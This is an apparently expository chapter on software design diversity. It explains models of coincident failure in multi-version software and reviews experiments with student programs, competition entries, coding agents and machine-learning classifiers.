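A real project has too few versions to estimate difficulty. With two versions, the observed proportion of failures on a demand can only be 0, one half or 1. On a demand of difficulty 0.1, the highest in Eckhardt and Lee's invented distribution, both versions succeed 81% of the time, and the demand then looks no harder than any other. An assessor would need about 300 versions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure on a demand of difficulty 0.01. Littlewood and colleagues cite a method by Nicola and Goyal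 (1990) for estimating the variance of difficulty (θ) from a large experimental sample of versions.

More testing of the two versions does not solve this problem, because it improves knowledge of that pair and not of the population. Assessing the finished system depends on knowledge of the pair, and Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the assessor has to measure the system itself. The assessor then treats the two channels as a single program, so demonstrating a low probability of failure on demand (pfd) takes as many failure-free demands as it would for one version.

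An assessor can still use the models to reject claims that are too strong. Littlewood and colleagues suggest dividing the demands into classes, such as a plant's modes of operation, and testing each version separately in each class. The assessor multiplies the two pfds within each class and then averages the products, giving each class its share of demands as a weight. Suppose that two versions each have a pfd of 0.0001 on 90% of demands and 0.01 on the other 10%. Their overall pfds are 0.00109, which would give 0.0000012 if the failures were independent. Multiplying within the classes gives

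0.9 × 0.0001² + 0.1 × 0.01² = 0.00001,

which is about eight times higher. Difficulty probably varies within each class too, so the assessor should expect the true value to be higher still. A regulator could therefore treat 0.00001 as a *claim limit* and refuse to accept any lower figure that rests only on the two versions' separate pfds. The limit is not an estimate of the system's pfd. This particular pair could still do better than the limit, but the company would need evidence about how the two versions fail together.

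Developers can use rules from the models, such as the one about mixing equally good methods, to choose between designs before the teams start work. These rules are inequalities, so they do not show how much better the preferred design will be. Salako and Strigini (2013) say in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that, after delivery, such results can support only the claim that the company chose a suitable way of developing the system.

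### Influences that reach both teams

Real teams often have similar training, work from one specification and receive the same corrections to it. Salako and Strigini show that only some of these similarities violate the assumption of independent selection.

Programmers who learned from the same textbooks may have the same blind spots. Demands that expose those blind spots then have high difficulty, but two isolated teams still make separate draws from the population. A mistake in a settled specification has the same effect. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. One contributing factor was a requirement that delayed the ground spoilers and reverse thrust until the struts of both main landing gears registered the aircraft's weight. Any team that programmed this requirement correctly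 would have produced the same delay. If we count unsafe behaviour as failure, the difficulty of that landing was close to 1, which the Eckhardt–Lee model can represent without change.

The assumption fails when something that could have turned out differently affects both projects. Salako and Strigini call this a *common influence*. Examples are a change to the delivery date, a clarification of the specification, or the choice of a compiler or a set of tests for both teams. Let E stand for the influence, which takes the value e in a particular project, and let θA(x, e) and θB(x, e) be the two difficulties of demand x when it does. Once both x and e are fixed, the teams' selections are independent, so

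probability that both fail on x, given e = θA(x, e) × θB(x, e).

Now average over the values that the influence might take. If θA(x) and θB(x) are the average difficulties of x over all values of E, the definition of covariance gives

probability that both fail on x = θA(x) × θB(x) + Cov over E of θA(x, E) and θB(x, E).

The failures are therefore no longer independent even when the demand is fixed, unless this covariance happens to be zero. Averaging over the demand profile turns the first product into the Littlewood–Miller formula, and the whole expression becomes

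probability that both fail = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) + average over demands of the covariance caused by E.

For example, suppose that one of two compilers has a fault that makes a particular demand x harder to handle, and that nobody knows which compiler it is. A version fails on x with probability 0.5 if its team uses the faulty compiler and 0.1 if it uses the other. If the manager picks one compiler at random for both teams, each version fails on x with probability 0.3, and both fail with probability

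0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.13.

If each team instead picked its own compiler at random, the probability would be 0.3² = 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the covariance that the shared compiler causes.

If x has probability 0.001 and no version fails on any other demand, the pair's average pfd is 0.00013. Independent failures would account for only 0.00000009 of this. Variation in difficulty between demands adds about 0.00009, and the shared compiler adds 0.00004.

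A failure is now evidence about the project as well as the demand. If the first version fails on x, the chance that the manager picked the faulty compiler rises from 50% to 83%, so the chance that the second version also fails on x rises from 30% to 43%, even though the observer already knew the demand was x.

For someone who already knew that both teams had used the faulty compiler, the difficulty of x is 0.5, both versions fail on it with probability 0.25, and one version's failure gives no further information about the other's. Whether two developments count as independent therefore depends on what the person calculating knows. Salako argues from this that assuming independent selection amounts to assuming complete knowledge of whatever makes the developments depend on each other.

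### When to separate the teams and when to connect them

Suppose two teams follow identical processes and share one influence. Salako and Strigini prove that replacing it with two independent influences, each with the same probabilities as the original, never increases the pair's average pfd. Because the processes are identical, the covariance on each demand is the variance of θ(x, E), which cannot be negative. Making the influences independent removes this covariance. In the compiler example, letting each team pick its own compiler reduces the probability of joint failure on x from 0.13 to 0.09.

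The replacement must leave each team's own process unchanged. If both teams share one set of tests, a manager can separate the teams by generating a second set in the same way. Cancelling the tests would also remove the shared influence, but it would probably make both versions worse.

Eckhardt and Lee's pessimistic result therefore does not depend on perfect isolation between the teams. For identical processes, independent selection gives the lowest average probability of joint failure, and an influence that affects both teams can only raise it.

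If the teams follow different processes, the covariance can have either sign. Separation is still sure to help if the covariance is non-negative for every demand and all values of the other shared influences. Salako and Strigini give the delivery date as a plausible example, since extra time should make every demand less difficult for both teams. A manager could avoid a shared deadline by buying one version ready-made, but that version might differ in many other ways from the one the team would have written, in which case the theorem would not apply.

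If the covariance is never positive, the teams should stay connected. In the compiler example, the manager could require the teams to use different compilers. Exactly one team then has the faulty compiler, so both versions fail on x with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 when the teams choose separately. Salako and Strigini suggest a similar rule for algorithms, which lets the teams choose freely as long as their choices differ. Someone has to compare those choices during development, so complete isolation is not always best.

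Communication can also help by improving the individual versions, even if it makes their failures more dependent. Suppose that 30% of versions fail on a demand because a passage in the specification is ambiguous. Two isolated teams both fail on it with probability 0.09. If one team asks about the passage and the manager sends the answer to both, a good answer cuts each version's probability of failing to 0.05, while a misleading one raises it to 0.6.

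If 10% of answers are misleading, a single version fails with probability 0.105 and both fail with probability 0.038. The answer is worth sending, although the versions now fail together three and a half times as often as they would if they failed independently on this demand. If 30% of answers are misleading, a single version's failure probability still falls, to 0.215, but the probability that both fail rises to 0.11. With these figures, the answer helps the pair only if fewer than about 24% of answers are misleading, but it helps a single version up to about 45%. A manager who looked only at the quality of individual versions might therefore send answers that make the system worse.

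Salako and Strigini give no general rule for whether teams should communicate, because the answer depends on probabilities like these. But they prove that Littlewood and Miller's result for indifferent companies still holds when the teams share influences.

### How testing changes a pair

The models described so far take each version as its team finished it. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) add a stage in which the teams debug their versions, and they compare ways of testing them. A *test suite* is a set of demands on which a team runs its version, and the model treats it as a random draw from all the suites that the same procedure could generate. Popov and Littlewood assume at first that testers notice every failure and that programmers completely remove the faults behind it without adding new ones. Testing can then change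 a version's score on a demand from 1 to 0 but never from 0 to 1. It can do so even on a demand outside the suite, because one fault often causes failures on many demands.

If the teams use separately drawn suites, their versions' failures remain independent once the demand is fixed. If they use the same suite, that suite is a common influence. Let θ(x, t) be the probability that a version still fails on x after testing with suite t. For two teams with the same process,

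probability that both fail on x = (average of θ(x, T))² + Var of θ(x, T),

where T is a randomly drawn suite and both the average and the variance are over suites. The variance is zero only if every suite is equally effective against failures on x, which Popov and Littlewood consider unrealistic. It can be as high as 0.25, if half the suites eliminate all failures on x and the other half leave every program failing.

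Take a fault that makes 40% of programs fail on x, and suppose that a random suite has an even chance of exposing it.

| Testing | One version fails on x | Both versions fail on x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| A separate suite for each version | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| One suite for both versions | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Two suites, both used on both versions | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Testing both versions with one shared test suite halves the probability that they fail together. Using a separate suite for each version reduces it to a quarter, because a shared suite that misses a fault in one version also misses it in the other.

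If generating tests is expensive and running them is cheap, running both suites on both versions can be a better use of money than giving each version its own suite. Popov and Littlewood expect this to make the system more reliable, unless the extra testing finds no faults. In the example, the extra testing improves each version but not the pair, because either way the pair fails only if both versions contain the fault and both suites miss it. The pair would become more reliable if its versions failed on x because of different faults and each suite could expose only the fault in the other team's version. If running tests is the main expense, each version should have its own suite. If generating and running tests are both expensive, the model alone is not enough to choose between the two approaches.

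For teams that use different methods, a covariance replaces the variance. It could be negative, and a single shared suite would then be cheaper and better than two separate ones. Popov and Littlewood do not know what conditions would produce a negative covariance, or whether it is realistic. They also point out that testing could in theory make the remaining difficulty the same on every demand, so that failures became independent, but it could equally make difficulty vary more.

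In *back-to-back testing*, testers run both versions on the same demands and look for different outputs. This takes less effort because they don't need to know the correct output, but they may miss a failure if both versions give the same wrong answer. In the worst case, all coincident failures are identical. The teams then remove only faults in one version that the other would have compensated for, so the system does not improve.

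Programs 1 and 3 from the five-demand example show how this happens. Program 1 fails on x2 and x4, and program 3 fails on x3 and x4. Their pfds are 0.0055 and 0.0085, and they fail together with probability 0.0045. Suppose that back-to-back testing removes the failures on x2 and x3 but not the identical failures on x4. Each version's pfd falls to 0.0045 while the system's stays at 0.0045, so the system is now no better than either version alone.

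Popov and Littlewood suggest that a clarification sent to all teams acts like a shared test suite that covers only a few demands. An incorrect instruction does the reverse, changing scores on the affected demands from 0 to 1 in every version.

### Whether probability applies to software at all

Some engineers reject the whole approach, arguing that a program's failures cannot be random because it always responds to the same demand in the same way. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, answer that deterministic behaviour is not necessarily predictable. As with the reactor's emergencies, nobody knows which demand will come next. Littlewood and colleagues add, as another reason to use probability, that software failures are often hard to reproduce because they depend on conditions such as what other programs on the same computer are doing.

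Daniels and Tudor accept that a run of a program either succeeds or fails, but they object to treating successive runs as a *Bernoulli process*, in which every trial has the same chance of failure and no trial affects another. Programs store information between runs. A program with a 16-bit counter might work 65,535 times and then fail when the counter returns to zero on the next run. The environment also changes. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run without failure for 35,040 hours, and fail on 29 February 2020. Daniels and Tudor conclude that a long record without failures can create too much confidence, although they allow that the Bernoulli assumption might hold for a simple safety interlock that stores nothing.

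Industrial standards also differ. Daniels and Tudor report that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts such statistical methods, while the aviation standard DO-178C does not. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* describes the methods as successful in assessing protection software for British nuclear power plants.

Ladkin's *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022) replies that Daniels and Tudor's examples do not meet the conditions for a Bernoulli process. This seems right, because four years of operation without a 29 February are not a representative sample of the demands the program will meet, and runs linked by a counter are not independent trials. But an assessor may not know about the counter or the calendar fault, and so may wrongly believe the conditions hold. The examples are therefore a good reason to be cautious about predicting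 reliability from past operation.

Estimating a pfd from a record without failures requires a long series of independent demands with an unchanging profile. The Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models concern a single demand, so dependence between demands and changes in the profile are a weaker objection to them. The formula E[θ²] requires only that the next demand be uncertain and that its description include everything that determines whether each version fails. For the counter, the description must include the number of earlier runs. Salako and Strigini note that if the description still omits some cause of failure, the score can be a probability between 0 and 1 instead of 0 or 1.

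A demand is harder to define for software that runs continuously, such as flight control. An earlier fault may have made the versions' stored values differ, and because the model counts those values as part of the input, the versions no longer receive the same inputs. Littlewood and colleagues consider it hopelessly difficult to model how these inputs are related from one step to the next. They recommend treating a much longer period, such as a whole flight, as one demand.

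## Dependence measured in sets of real programs

To test the models on real software, researchers need many versions of one program and a record of how each behaves on the same demands. The share of versions that fail on demand x is an estimate of θ(x). Companies seldom have more than three versions, so the evidence comes from student experiments, programming competitions and, recently, AI coding agents.

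Rejecting independence is easier than measuring difficulty. Salako points out that Knight and Leveson tested whether 27 finished programs failed independently, whereas Eckhardt and Lee's result concerns the average over all the pairs a process might produce. Some pairs can be dependent even when the average shows independence, because positive and negative covariances may cancel. Data must show that difficulty varies between demands to support the Eckhardt–Lee model. Testing the Littlewood–Miller model also requires versions from at least two methods, so that θA and θB can be compared.

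### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program checks radar readings against fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson first required each program to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random demands and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program.

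Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of demands. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 demands. They did so on 1,255, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

That test doesn't measure difficulty, but the experiment also recorded how many programs failed on each demand. The last column of the table shows the results expected if every demand had the same difficulty, 0.0007, which is the average pfd.

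| Programs that failed | Estimated θ(x) | Demands observed | Demands expected if difficulty is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 983,539 | 981,210 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 15,206 | 18,619 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 551 | 170 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 343 | 1 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 361 | 0.004 |

Four or more programs failed on each of 361 demands, whereas the expected number of such demands under constant difficulty is 0.004. Failures cluster because one fault can affect many similar demands, but even with clustering, the chance of seeing 361 or more would be less than 1 in 80,000. The data therefore reject independence and support varying difficulty.

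The same counts give the average reliability of a pair. If k programs fail on a demand, k(k − 1)/2 pairs fail together on it. Summing these over all demands and dividing by the 351 pairs gives an average of 13 joint failures per million demands. A single program fails on average 702 times per million, so a pair would fail together about 0.5 times per million if failures were independent. The coincident-failure ratio is therefore about 26, but this is only a rough estimate because one program caused half of the failures.

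After one program has failed, the chance that a second fails on the same demand is 1.8%, compared with 0.07% when nothing is known about the first. A 1-out-of-2 system still fails 54 times less often than a single program. A 2-out-of-3 system fails 19 times less often, on about 37 demands per million. No demand has an estimated difficulty above 0.30, so a majority vote should help on all of them.

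The ratio also depends on what counts as a demand. Knight and Leveson treat each test as an unusual event that might occur every ten minutes with a real radar, while the program runs once a second. If every run counted as a demand and no program ever failed on the routine ones, the ratio would be 600 times as high, at about 16,000, but the chance of a second failure after the first would still be 1.8%.

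### Pairs from different universities

The two groups of students provide a weak test of the Littlewood–Miller model if each university is treated as a method. Pairs with one program from each university failed together on an average of 10.9 demands per million. This is about 30 times the product of the two groups' average pfds, 0.36 per million, so the covariance is positive. Pairs from the same university failed together on an average of 14.7 demands per million. Mixing the universities therefore helped a little, but both groups tended to fail on the same demands.

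Salako adds a simple condition to his covariance formula to explain why only pairs that never failed together were negatively correlated. If two reliable programs sometimes fail together, and one of them fails alone no more often than they fail together, their correlation must be positive, because they succeed together far more often than the other program fails alone.

For two programs from different universities, a single joint failure could be enough to make the correlation positive. Program 3 failed on 2,297 of the million demands and program 12 on 427, so independence predicts 0.98 joint failures. They failed together once, which makes their correlation slightly positive. For every pair from different universities that never failed together, independence predicted fewer than 0.7 joint failures, so having none isn't surprising. Even a million tests were too few to show that any of these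 pairs was negatively correlated.

### Faults that rarely or often coincide

Bishop describes stronger evidence of negative correlation from a follow-up to the Project on Diverse Software, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a simple reactor protection program. The researchers switched on individual faults in early versions of the programs and measured how often each pair of faults caused failures together. Some pairs coincided far less often than independence predicts. In these pairs, a fault in one program caused failures only by producing a 1 when the correct output was 0, and a fault in the other only by producing a 0 when the correct output was 1, so the two faults never caused failures together.

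This experiment compared faults rather than whole versions, so it does not test either model. But it shows that ordinary programming mistakes can have opposite effects.

Other pairs of faults in the reactor programs coincided much more often than independence predicts, even when they had nothing in common. Bishop traced some of this to *error masking*. One output was 1 if any of several conditions was true, so a mistake in calculating one condition had no effect unless all the others were false. Suppose that the correct output is 0 with probability P0, and that two programs make independent internal mistakes with probabilities a and b. Each mistake then causes a failure with probability aP0 or bP0, and both do so with probability abP0. The coincident-failure ratio is

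abP0 / (aP0 × bP0) = 1/P0.

If the output should be 0 on 5% of demands, the ratio is 20, however rare the mistakes are. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, masking makes θ(x) zero on the other 95%, which is one way difficulty can vary. Bishop calculates that masking could produce ratios of 10 to 100 in the anti-missile problem, so that problem may be close to a worst case. The estimate of 26 from Knight and Leveson's programs is in that range.

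### NASA's programs for an aircraft sensor unit

In another experiment, programmers at four American universities wrote twenty versions of a program that calculates acceleration from redundant sensors and detects which sensors have failed. Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, counted how many versions failed on each of about 920,000 demands. Their counts are a measured equivalent of the distribution that Eckhardt and Lee had to invent. On 91.8% of demands no version failed, on 5.9% one failed, on 2.3% two failed, and on 0.04% between three and eight failed.

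The average pfd is 0.0053. Two different versions fail together with an average probability of 0.00014, about five times the value expected under independence. This is again evidence that difficulty varies, but a few unreliable programs dominate the averages. In almost all the double failures, both versions were among the three least reliable.

Walker and Caglayan also read the source code and found that some correlated failures came from related misconceptions, such as assuming that a certain combination of sensor readings could not occur. Other pairs of versions contained unrelated mistakes that tended to cause failures on the same demands, for example when the sensors were badly misaligned or the permitted tolerance was very small. This fits the Eckhardt–Lee model well, because such demands are hard for several reasons and programmers can fail on them by making different mistakes.

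One version's failures were negatively correlated with those of two others. A wrongly initialised variable made it fail on more than 5% of demands. Negative correlation is easier to achieve with a version this unreliable, because it only has to fail on fewer than about one in twenty of the demands on which the other version fails.

Walker and Caglayan used the estimated difficulties to predict the reliability of larger voting systems. With up to eleven versions, the predicted failure probability fell by a factor of about 100 when the versions came from all four universities and about 10 when they came from one. They concluded that mixing methods makes redundancy more effective.

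This comparison is doubtful because each university supplied only five versions. If one of the five fails on a demand, the estimated difficulty is 0.2, but if the same version is the only one of twenty to fail, the estimate is 0.05. The prediction therefore favours the larger pool even if the universities are identical. When Walker and Caglayan formed systems only from existing versions, the mixed pool improved less than the separate ones. They attributed this to the greater influence of a few unreliable versions.

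Bishop reports that groups of three NASA versions with a majority vote failed, on average, only four times less often than a single version. In a later flight-control experiment at the University of Iowa and Rockwell, the factor was about 13. The gain varied greatly between groups. In the NASA experiment, 60% to 80% of the groups never failed, depending on the operating mode, while 10% failed at least 80% as often as a single version.

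### Thousands of programs for the same problem

A sample of twenty or thirty programs gives only a coarse estimate of θ(x). Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, used an archive of over 2.5 million programs submitted by people around the world to the Online Judge, a programming competition website with more than 1,500 problems. For each problem he studied, he ran the programs automatically, usually on 2,500 or 10,000 demands, and compared their outputs with those of a correct program. From the results he calculated the difficulty function directly, along with the reliability of pairs drawn from the pool.

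Van der Meulen and his colleagues studied how dependence changes with reliability by removing the least reliable programs from a pool step by step and recalculating the results for the rest. According to Salako, in three problems studied this way, pairs from the full pools failed together slightly more often than they would if their failures were independent. As less reliable programs were removed, the gain from using a pair fell further short of what independence would give. Across the wider study, van der Meulen found that adding a second version reduced the failure probability by a factor of about 100 on average when the programs were reliable.

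Unreliable programs fail almost independently partly for an arithmetic reason. E[θ²] cannot exceed E[θ], so the coincident-failure ratio cannot exceed 1/E[θ]. Programs that fail on half of all demands can have a ratio of at most 2, whatever their mistakes. At an average pfd of 0.0001, the limit is 10,000. If adding a second program reduces the pfd a hundredfold at that level, the second program fails on 1% of the demands on which the first fails, and the ratio is 100. For programs with a pfd of 0.01, independence would predict the same hundredfold gain. Tests on poor programs therefore don't show that better ones will also fail almost independently.

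The results also depended on the problem. In the 3n+1 problem, programs must find the length of the longest number sequence that a simple rule produces. Salako reports that even the most reliable programs for this problem had strongly correlated failures. For Factovisors, where programs must determine whether one number divides the factorial of another, the correlation became much weaker in the most reliable pools. A ratio measured for one specification therefore does not reliably predict the ratio for another.

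Pairing programs written in different languages allows a test of the Littlewood–Miller model. Van der Meulen found that mixing C, C++ and Pascal gave a further gain, but not a large one. None of the averages that Salako describes showed negative correlation. He infers that different languages alone do not make development processes different enough to produce it.

This is the most direct test of varying difficulty, because the large pools give estimates of θ(x) with little sampling error. But competition entries are short, and their programmers work without supervision. Discarding bad programs from a pool may also differ from improving a company's process, since better testing changes which faults remain in every program.

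### Programs written by coding agents

A coding agent is a language model combined with software, called a harness, that lets it write, run and revise code. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with these agents as the programmers. They used five harnesses and 23 models, and asked each combination they tested for one program in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests. Ron and colleagues then ran these versions on a million random demands.

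Twenty-seven versions never failed, but two or more of the others failed together on 429 demands, where independence predicts 115.36. This result alone only rejects independence. The count is 3.7 times the prediction, compared with about ten times for the students' programs, but the test counts a demand once whether two versions fail on it or twenty.

The other published figures fit a simple pattern of concentrated failures, in which 18 of the 48 versions fail together on the same 419 demands and two others fail together on a further ten. With that pattern, 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three would never fail under a majority vote, and the average group would fail 130.99 times. Ron and colleagues report both numbers. The estimated difficulty therefore clearly varies, from 18/48, or about 0.38, on the 419 demands to at most 0.02 on almost all others.

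| Per million demands | Students' programs | Agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 702 | 387 |
| Two versions both fail | 13 | 57 |
| Value for two under independence | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Coincident-failure ratio | 26 | 380 |
| Majority of three fails | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs were individually better than the students', but pairs of them failed together more than four times as often. When one of the agents' programs failed, the chance that a second also failed was about 15%, compared with 1.8% for the students' programs.

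Most of the failures seem to come from one mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger if the triangle has an angle above 90 degrees. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification, but here the agents seem to have got the geometry wrong, and a clearer specification might not have helped.

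The results by language show that the mistake was common in all three.

| Language | Versions | Versions that fail on the 419 demands | Coincident failures expected | Coincident failures observed | Average failures of one version | Average joint failures of two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18 | 5 | 23.97 | 419 | 699 | 27 |
| Rust | 17 | 8 | 4.91 | 419 | 197 | 86 |
| Pascal | 13 | 5 | 2.70 | 419 | 204 | 54 |

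Of the three languages, Python had the highest average pfd because one Python version failed 10,469 times, but pairs of Python versions failed together least often. A company choosing a language for a 1-out-of-2 system by the average pfd of single versions would have ranked Python last, although it was the best choice.

If each language counts as a method, the Littlewood–Miller covariance is positive for every pair of languages, since all three difficulty functions peak on the same demands. Pairs in different languages failed together on about 58 demands per million, and pairs in the same language on about 55, so changing the language brought no benefit. Changing the harness did not prevent identical failures either, as 87 pairs from different harnesses failed on exactly the same demands. The 11 accepted versions from OpenAI's Codex never failed, so in this experiment using Codex for every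 version would have worked at least as well as mixing agents, though nobody could have known beforehand that it was the best.

Ron and colleagues regard the drop from 387 failures for a single version to 131 for a majority of three as strong evidence that the approach is useful. Much of the drop comes from outvoting a very unreliable Python version. Without it, the average would fall only from 173 to 123. Voting protected poorly against mistakes that versions had in common. On the 419 shared demands, voting among three reduces the chance of failure only from 0.38 to 0.31, because the difficulty is already close to one half, the point at which voting stops helping.

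Each combination of harness, model and language produced only one program. The experiment therefore estimates difficulty for this mixture of agents and cannot separate differences between agents from variation between repeated attempts by the same agent.

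## The models applied to learned classifiers

The Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models only require that a program fail on some demands and succeed on others, so they also apply to learned classifiers. A *classifier* is a program that assigns each input to a category. An algorithm trains the classifier on examples by adjusting its numerical settings until its outputs mostly match the correct answers, or *labels*. A language model that answers multiple-choice questions can also count as a classifier.

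| Term in the models | Meaning for classifiers |
|---|---|
| Version | One trained model |
| Demand x | One input to classify |
| Probability of failure on demand (pfd) | The model's error rate on inputs as they arise in use |
| Methodology | The training recipe: the data, the architecture (how the network is laid out), the objective (the quantity that training minimises) and the choice of random seed |
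| Difficulty θ(x) | The share of models from the recipe that misclassify x |

The *random seed* is a number that determines a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. If a recipe does not fix the seed, each new seed gives a new draw from the population of models the recipe can produce.

Some writing on AI safety still assumes that models fail independently. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025), for example, describes deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, as using "models that make independent errors". Training with different random seeds can make the selection of networks independent, but by Eckhardt and Lee's theorem their failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult.

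Engineers who run several models side by side call the approach N-version machine learning. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes two of its measures. *Coverage of errors* is the share of inputs on which at least one model is right, so it equals 1 minus the probability that all fail. *Certainty* is the share on which all are right.

Coverage and certainty both depend on what counts as a demand. Suppose a picture shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. If the whole picture is one demand, both detectors have failed and coverage is 0. If each object is a demand, coverage is two-thirds and certainty is one-third. Nagao and Machida recommend treating each object as a demand.

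### Estimating difficulty by retraining

A company can rarely afford to commission ten versions of a program, but it can often train ten small classifiers by running the same training procedure with ten random seeds. If k of m models misclassify input x, k/m is an estimate of θ(x).

To find how often two models fail together, we need θ(x)², and squaring k/m gives too high a value. The square is an average over all m² ways of picking a first and a second model, and in m of these the same model is picked twice. A model fails together with itself with probability θ(x), not θ(x)². The expected value of the squared share is therefore

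(1/m) × θ(x) + (1 − 1/m) × θ(x)² = θ(x)² + θ(x) × (1 − θ(x)) / m.

The remedy, as in the count of joint failures for Knight and Leveson's programs, is to use only pairs of different models, which gives

estimate of θ(x)² = k(k − 1) / (m(m − 1)).

With ten models and a difficulty of 0.1, the squared share averages 0.019, almost twice the true 0.01. The error matters most for models that rarely fail. If a recipe's average pfd is 0.01 and two of its models fail together with probability 0.0005, squaring the shares from five models gives about 0.0024, nearly five times the true value.

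For different recipes, multiplying the observed shares is correct because no model belongs to both groups. An experimenter who squares shares for single-recipe pairs and multiplies them for mixed pairs will therefore find an apparent benefit from mixing even if the recipes are identical. In the example, with two groups of five models from the same recipe, the estimated probability that two models fail together would be 0.0024 within a group and 0.0005 across groups.

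Ten retrained models form 45 pairs, but each model appears in nine of them, so the pairs are not independent. Retraining the largest language models many times would also cost far too much.

Researchers can instead ask one language model the same question repeatedly, since its answers may vary. The model then has a probability of failing on each question, like the pumps in Littlewood's version of the Hughes model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) collects five answers from each model to each question and, for each pair of models, compares every answer from one with every answer from the other. This can show how a pair of existing models behaves on each question, but it cannot replace retraining, because a model's repeated answers all come from the same weights.

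### Two kinds of network reading digits

A small early experiment shows that mixing architectures can reduce the coincident-failure ratio without making a pair safer. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) tested five networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Two were fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, and three were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Networks of the same kind differed only in the numerical precision of their settings.

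Doran and Reif give each network's error rate and the share of images that each pair classified correctly. These figures determine how often both networks in a pair were wrong.

| Pair | Images both misclassify | Value under independence | Coincident-failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks | 126 | 2.4 | 52 |
| Two convolutional networks (average of 3 pairs) | 26 | 0.19 | 137 |
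| One of each kind (average of 6 pairs) | 26 | 0.67 | 39 |

The mixed pairs have the lowest ratio, but they fail together as often as the convolutional pairs. When a convolutional network misclassified an image, a second network also misclassified it about 60% of the time, whether the second was fully connected or convolutional. Mixed pairs fail together much less often than the average of the two single-architecture results, as the inequality for mixed methods leads one to expect. But a company that already knew the convolutional networks were better would have gained nothing by mixing. Each network was trained only once at each precision, so the counts are better evidence about these particular networks than about the two recipes.

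Comparing outputs would not have caught most of the shared failures either. In one mixed pair, the two classifiers had 25 misclassified images in common and gave the same wrong digit on 19 of them.

Doran and Reif also split the 60,000 training images into halves and trained one convolutional network on each, so the two shared no training data. At the three precisions they tried, the combined pair classified between 99.50% and 99.57% of the test images correctly, while a single network trained on all the images scored between 99.51% and 99.61%. Each network in the pair had fewer examples to learn from, which offset any gain from using separate data.

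### Image classifiers under corruption

In *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) applied the Littlewood–Miller model to larger image classifiers. They trained 14 models of different designs, including convolutional networks, transformers (which relate all parts of an image to one another) and architectures found by automated search. They tested all 364 possible groups of three on ordinary photographs and on photographs corrupted by lines, water drops, checkerboards or plasma-like patterns.

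Their main measure of shared failure was *disagreement*, the share of images that exactly one of two models classifies correctly. If the models' error rates are p and q and their disagreement is D, then

probability that both fail = (p + q − D) / 2.

Disagreement is therefore a poor guide to joint failure unless the error rates are also known. Two models that each fail on 1% of images can disagree on at most 2%, whereas two that fail independently on 30% disagree on 42%. High disagreement may mean that the models are poor, which may be why groups with more disagreement tended to improve less on their best member.

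A second measure, *attribution diversity*, is the extent to which models rely on different pixels. Groups with higher attribution diversity tended to gain more from averaging their members' outputs. With majority voting, however, most groups did worse than their best member alone. Training models to disagree did not make them more resistant to corruption. The most effective training objective balanced the group's accuracy against that of its members and gave a clear advantage on three of the four corruptions.

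Rosales and colleagues based the work on a misreading of the theory. They state that if two methodologies have different difficulty functions, their failures "will be negatively correlated", because the covariance of the functions can be negative. Different functions make a negative covariance possible but do not guarantee it.

Their own data include a counterexample. ResNet50, a convolutional network, misclassified 24% of ordinary photographs and 65% of those with lines. DeiT-base, a transformer, misclassified 17% and 36%. If the two kinds of photograph are equally common and the models fail independently within each kind, both fail on 13.7% of photographs, whereas multiplying their overall error rates gives 11.7%. The models differ greatly, but lines make photographs harder for both. All twelve models in this comparison did worse on photographs with lines, so the difference between the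 two kinds raises the covariance of every pair's failures. A pair's failures could still be negatively correlated overall, but only if the two models had strongly opposite weaknesses within each kind.

Rosales and colleagues did not estimate the covariance of difficulty functions, and most of their recipes produced only one model, too few to estimate it. They suggest that a good model may gain nothing from a worse partner because the two models' common failures are not negatively correlated. Their experiment is useful evidence about which groups of classifiers are accurate, but it does not show negative correlation.

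### Shared errors in commercial systems

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, measured joint failures directly. They used records from 2020 to 2022 of commercial systems for recognising facial emotions, spoken commands and sentiment in text. Each of the eleven datasets covered three competing systems. The systems are old, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but few later measurements are as easy to compare with the models. The table shows four of the datasets.

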